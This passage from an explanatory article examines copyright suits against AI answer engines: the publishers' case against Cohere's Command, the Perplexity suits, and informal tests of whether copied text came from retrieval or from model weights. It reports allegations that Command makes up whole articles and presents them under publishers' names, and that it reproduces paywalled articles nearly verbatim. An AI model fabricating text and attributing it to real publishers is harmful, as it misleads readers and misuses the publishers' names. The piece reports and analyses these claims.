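The publishers also object to "substitutive summaries", which they say copy phrases and follow an article's organisation, style and punctuation. Cohere replied that Command puts facts into new sentences, and that any copying of expression is minimal. McMahon agreed that Cohere may republish the facts. Under the law she applied, a report that arranges and phrases the same facts differently doesn't infringe. But she found that some of the examples were nearly identical to the articles, so she left the question of similarity for a jury.

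Cohere also cited an earlier case to suggest that copying about 20% of an article is generally acceptable, while copying well over half usually isn't. Copying eight paragraphs out of ten would fail even by that measure. But McMahon refused to use a word count, because the importance of the copied parts matters as well as their length.

Like Szpunar's approach, this American one protects expression and leaves facts free to use. The main difference is that Szpunar also asks whether the answer removes the reader's need for the article, whereas McMahon asked whether the protected parts were substantially similar. The publishers' word "substitutive" describes the commercial harm, but a summary that replaced an article without borrowing any of its expression would probably be lawful under both approaches.

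McMahon ruled on 13 November 2025 that all the disputed claims could proceed. As in Getty's California case, the ruling took the claimants' allegations as true, so she didn't decide whether Command had copied anything. Cohere hadn't asked her to dismiss some of the most direct claims. The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade body, lists these as copying for training, crawling websites for retrieval, and delivering full copies or substantial excerpts.

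### Switching retrieval off

Users of Command can turn retrieval off. The publishers say that if someone then requests a particular article, Command will often make up the entire text and present it under the publisher's name.

This contrast is an informal test of where an answer came from, and anyone with access to Command can run it in a minute. Switching retrieval off removes the fetched pages from the input but leaves the weights unchanged. If Command reproduces an article with retrieval on and invents one with it off, the copied text very probably came from the fetched page. If it reproduces the article both times, the weights were sufficient, and nobody can tell from this comparison whether the answer with retrieval on relied on them or on the page.

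The publishers describe "common-sense" questions with retrieval on, some of which named a topic rather than an article, and requests for particular articles with retrieval off. Because the prompts differed, this isn't a controlled experiment. A proper test would use the same prompts with retrieval on and off and report every result, including failures.

A test with retrieval off would also need many attempts. If the model had a 1% chance of reproducing an article from its weights, ten attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. The cleanest test would use articles published after training ended. The weights can't contain those, so a long verbatim copy would have to come from retrieval or from the prompt.

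The invented articles also cast further doubt on the dolphin example, because Gemini's answer looks much like what Command allegedly produces without an article to draw on. This resemblance doesn't prove anything about Gemini, since it is a different product and can presumably invent details about a page it has fetched. But it is a reason to look for evidence that Gemini fetched the page instead of presuming that it did.

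Command also has a panel that helps with tracing, called "Under the Hood", which lists the documents behind an answer and lets the user open full copies of them. McMahon, following the publishers' complaint, describes these as the sources Command relied on. Like any retrieval log, such a panel shows which documents reached the model but not whether the model used them. For the *New Yorker* article, though, eight nearly identical paragraphs show that the model used the page.

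The panel may also add to Cohere's liability. The publishers say that it displays whole articles, including paywalled ones, and that this display is a further infringement. A company could avoid this problem by keeping the full copies in a private log and showing users only a link, but they would then be less able to check what the model had received.

The publishers brought a separate claim for trademark infringement because the invented articles carried their names, though they had contributed nothing to the text. Cohere argued that it used the names only to identify what the user had requested. McMahon doubted this and agreed with the publishers that the same reasoning would let any company put Chanel's name on handbags that Chanel hadn't made.

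### Perplexity and automated answers

Dow Jones, *The New York Times* and CNN have sued Perplexity, which searches the web and writes answers with citations. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* filed first, in October 2024, and the *Times* followed in December 2025. They say Perplexity copies their articles into its search index and its answers, and attributes invented text to them. In August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California. The ruling was about where to hear the case and didn't decide whether Perplexity had infringed.

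Perplexity argues that it isn't liable for answers its system produces automatically. US courts do require a deliberate act by the person who makes a copy. In 2008, for example, the federal appeals court in New York held that when Cablevision's customers recorded programmes on the company's remote equipment, the customers, not Cablevision, made the copies.

But someone using a video recorder chooses the programme, while someone who asks an answer engine about undecided voters hasn't chosen an article and may not know that one exists. The company's software selects the page, fetches it and determines how much to repeat. Perplexity's argument is stronger when a user supplies a link and asks for the full text.

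Even if users make the copies, the company may share liability. McMahon let such a claim against Cohere proceed because the publishers alleged that Cohere had designed Command to deliver copies, advertised it as a way to get news, and continued after they told it to stop. She ruled before the Supreme Court's decision on internet providers, which Midjourney now cites in its own defence, so this part of her reasoning may be less secure than the rest. In Europe, a provider whose business depends on the copying would struggle to use automation as an excuse under Szpunar's test.

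### Is retrieval harder to excuse?

Retrieval makes an article easier to identify as the source because there are fewer candidates, and checking a log or repeating the request without the article can test the connection. It also weakens some common defences. A company accused of training on a book can say that the model learned general patterns from millions of works. That argument is much less persuasive when the system selected one article, gave it to the model and returned most of its paragraphs.

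The US Copyright Office drew a similar distinction in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. Fair use depends partly on whether a use is transformative, meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. The Office considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when it produces summaries or abridged versions of works such as news articles instead of links to them. A reader can learn what happened from either the article or the summary, so the two serve much the same purpose. The Office advises on copyright but doesn't decide lawsuits, and McMahon's ruling didn't address fair use of the articles.

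The defendants' best argument is that copyright does not protect facts. This argument holds in both the United States and Europe, and it may protect most short answers to factual questions. Retrieval can make the defence easier to check, because a court can compare the answer with the exact page the model received. An engineer could also instruct the model to report facts in its own words and then measure how much of the page's wording remains in the answer.

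Cohere's objection to the evidence is also partly right. It complained that the 75 examples came from investigators who broke its terms of service and didn't behave like ordinary customers. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Court To Deny Cohere's Motion To Dismiss Copyright Case* reports Cohere's claim that infringing outputs hadn't reached "a meaningful segment of consumers". McMahon answered that outsiders can't see what other users receive, so investigators' examples are enough to begin a case. But the examples can't show how often Command copies articles, because nobody has said how many prompts the investigators tried. Cohere's records of customers' questions and the answers they received would allow a much better estimate, and the publishers can now ask for them.
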